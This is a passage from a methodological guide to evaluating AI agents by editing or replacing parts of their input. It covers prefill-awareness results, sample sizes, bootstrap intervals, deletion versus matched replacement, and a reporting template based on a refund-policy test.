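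Finally, the evaluator looks for signs that the agent noticed the edit, especially when the edited text is the agent's own earlier turn. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that contradicted a model's usual preferences, such as a liking for independent games over blockbusters. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether the text was its own, it identified 9 to 35 per cent of the insertions as not its own, depending on where they were, and never denied writing text it had written.

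Asking the model about the edit isn't enough, so the evaluator should track changes in behaviour separately from the model's comments. When the inserted text was an earlier turn, Claude returned to its usual preference in 28 per cent of cases while still accepting the text as its own. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether models recognised an insertion, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer.

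Wang and colleagues also found that their evaluation software had added hidden formatting tags to some earlier turns. Claude sometimes mentioned these tags when it identified a turn as foreign, and removing them substantially changed the results. Comparing the raw inputs of two arms character by character would reveal such accidental differences.

### How many answers each arm needs

Suppose the evaluator expects the agent to refuse 40 per cent of the time with the original text and 20 per cent with the substitute. A test has 80 per cent power if it would detect a real difference of this size in 80 per cent of repetitions. For refusal rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with average $\bar p$, the number of independent answers required per arm is

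$$n = \frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. With 0.4 and 0.2, the formula gives 81.2, so the evaluator needs 82 answers per arm. Smaller differences require many more:

| Refusal rates | Difference | Answers per arm |
|---|---|---|
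| 40% and 10% | 30 points | 32 |
| 40% and 20% | 20 points | 82 |
| 40% and 30% | 10 points | 356 |
| 40% and 35% | 5 points | 1,471 |

Studies often use 30 answers per arm. If both rates are near 50 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error on their difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.25$$

or 25 percentage points either way. That is acceptable for finding a line that switches a behaviour on or off, as CHIVE does with its wide thresholds, but not for showing that a line has no effect.

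To support a claim of no effect, the evaluator can report the largest effect the data still allow. In the earlier refund example, the sham edit lowered refusals from 90 to 88 per cent, with 200 answers per arm. The 90 per cent confidence interval for this drop runs from about −3 to 7 percentage points, so the test rules out a drop of more than about 7 points at the usual 5 per cent level. Kaplan reports such limits for every comparison that finds no change.

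Running the intact arm twice is another useful check, since any difference between the two runs must come from chance or the test setup. Kaplan did this for 40 versions of the models. On one set of questions, the two runs usually differed by about 3 percentage points, and the 95 per cent interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, about as many as chance would produce. Results for the same model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, which is a reason to run all the arms on the same server, in mixed order.

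### Sampling conversations as well as answers

A thousand answers to one customer give a precise result for that conversation, but say little about other customers. To make a claim about refund requests in general, the evaluator has to sample conversations too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas for comparing two models on the same questions, and they work equally well for two arms. With $n$ conversations and $K$ answers to each in both arms, the standard error of the average effect is

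$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{K}\right)}$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance of the true effect between conversations, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are each arm's average variance between answers to the same prompt. Increasing $K$ shrinks only the second term.

Suppose the effect of the policy page has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points between conversations, and answers within a conversation have a variance of 0.2 in each arm. The evaluator can collect 200 answers per arm. Ten conversations with 20 answers each give a 95 per cent margin of error of about 21 points, while 100 conversations with two answers each give about 10. Each conversation should appear in every arm so that the evaluator can calculate the difference in rates within each conversation. An easy or difficult customer then affects both sides of the comparison.

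A simple way to get the interval is the bootstrap:

1. Draw $n$ conversations at random from the $n$ in the test, allowing repeats.
2. Keep all the arms and answers of each conversation together.
3. Calculate the average effect.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

Drawing individual answers rather than whole conversations would treat the conversations as fixed, so the interval would apply only to them. Counting five paraphrases of one request as five conversations would also be wrong. Miller found that on DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each passage, grouping questions by passage in the calculation tripled the standard error.

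If every conversation uses the same two replacement pages, the interval doesn't account for how results might differ with other pages. Two pages can reveal a disagreement, but they are too few to estimate how much results vary between pages. An evaluator who wants to generalise to other pages needs a larger set and should vary the page from one conversation to the next.

Seven arms allow 21 pairwise comparisons, so some may look significant by chance. The evaluator should choose one main comparison in advance and correct the others for multiple testing. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, can apply Holm's procedure, which tests the smallest of $m$ p-values against 0.05/$m$, the next against 0.05/($m$ − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes,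 2026) extends Miller's approach to more than two language models in a single statistical model, which could also be used for several arms.

The classifier that labels the answers also adds error. In Kaplan's study, its random error caused only 2 to 16 per cent of the variability, so adding questions improved precision more than a better classifier would have. But if the classifier counts "I can't find the policy" as a refusal, it will distort the deletion arm's results in particular, and collecting more answers won't correct this. A person should therefore check a sample of labels from each arm.

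### Deletion or matched replacement as the default

There are strong practical reasons to delete a passage rather than replace it. Two laboratories that delete the same passage will usually produce the same input, which they usually won't if each writes its own replacement. Deletion adds no new facts, takes little work and can be applied to hundreds of passages. It also prevents an evaluator from trying several replacements until one gives a convenient result.

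The argument for matched replacement is that it avoids the side effects of deletion described earlier, such as references to text that is no longer there. Like replacement, deletion requires choices, because the evaluator has to decide what to do about headings and default system prompts. Publishing the replacement text makes matched replacement reproducible too, and choosing it before the first run prevents the evaluator from picking text that gives favourable results.

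An evaluation that makes a claim about a text's content should use matched replacement for its main estimate and also report deletion, so that others can compare results across studies. If the claim is about removing the text, and deployment would leave a gap in its place, deletion should be the main estimate. These recommendations are a judgement, because experiments support some parts of the design much better than others.

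| Recommendation | Basis |
|---|---|
| Include a sham edit of similar size | Experiments by Yang and colleagues, mostly on medical questions |
| Control for the length of the text | Experiments by Du on answers and Ovcharov on internal states |
| Avoid long attention masks as a neutral baseline | *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, mainly one small model |
| Use text that fits its surroundings | Experiments by Macar and colleagues on reasoning, with mixed results across tasks |
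| Pair the arms and resample whole conversations | Statistical theory |
| Use two replacements | Judgement: two is the fewest that can disagree |
| Drop arms in the order given above | Judgement |
| Test naturalness with blind judges | Judgement |

### What to report

Evaluators have no settled format to follow. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations are only beginning to emerge. NIST's *New Report* adds that common ways of analysing benchmark results can rest on unstated assumptions or misjudge uncertainty. The following template is short enough for a system card and is filled in with details from the refund test as an example.

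| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent refuses late refunds more often because the policy page states a 30-day limit |
| System | Model version, test dates, temperature, reasoning setting, system prompt and tools |
| Target text | The full policy page, as the search tool returned it |
| Exact substitute | "Refund policy. Returned items must be unused and in their original packaging. Please include your order number. We send refunds to the original payment method." |
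| Other arms | The exact text of the sham edit, second replacement, counterfactual edit and negative control, and what the deletion removed |
| Checks | Likelihood compared with 200 natural prompts, leak test, blind judgements, and comments by the agent about the edit |
| Outcome | "Does the agent decline to give a refund?", answered yes or no by the same classifier in every arm |
| Sample | 100 conversations, two answers per conversation in each arm |
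| Result | The rate in every arm, and the main difference with its 95 per cent interval |
| Decided in advance | The main comparison, the substitutes, the sample size and the rules for excluding answers |

The substitute in this example is short so that it fits in the table, but a real substitute should be about as long as the original page. If the original text is confidential, the evaluator can publish a version with the names changed and say whether the test gave the same result with that version.

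The report should also account for answers that the evaluator could not use. Du chose 1,200 questions by a fixed rule before seeing the results, but ten no longer qualified when he ran them again. He recalculated the results, first as if removing irrelevant passages had corrected all the missing answers, then as if it had corrected none. The share corrected stayed between 13.5 and 14.3 per cent, so the exclusions made little difference. The refund evaluator can do the same with conversations in which the agent never gives a clear decision.
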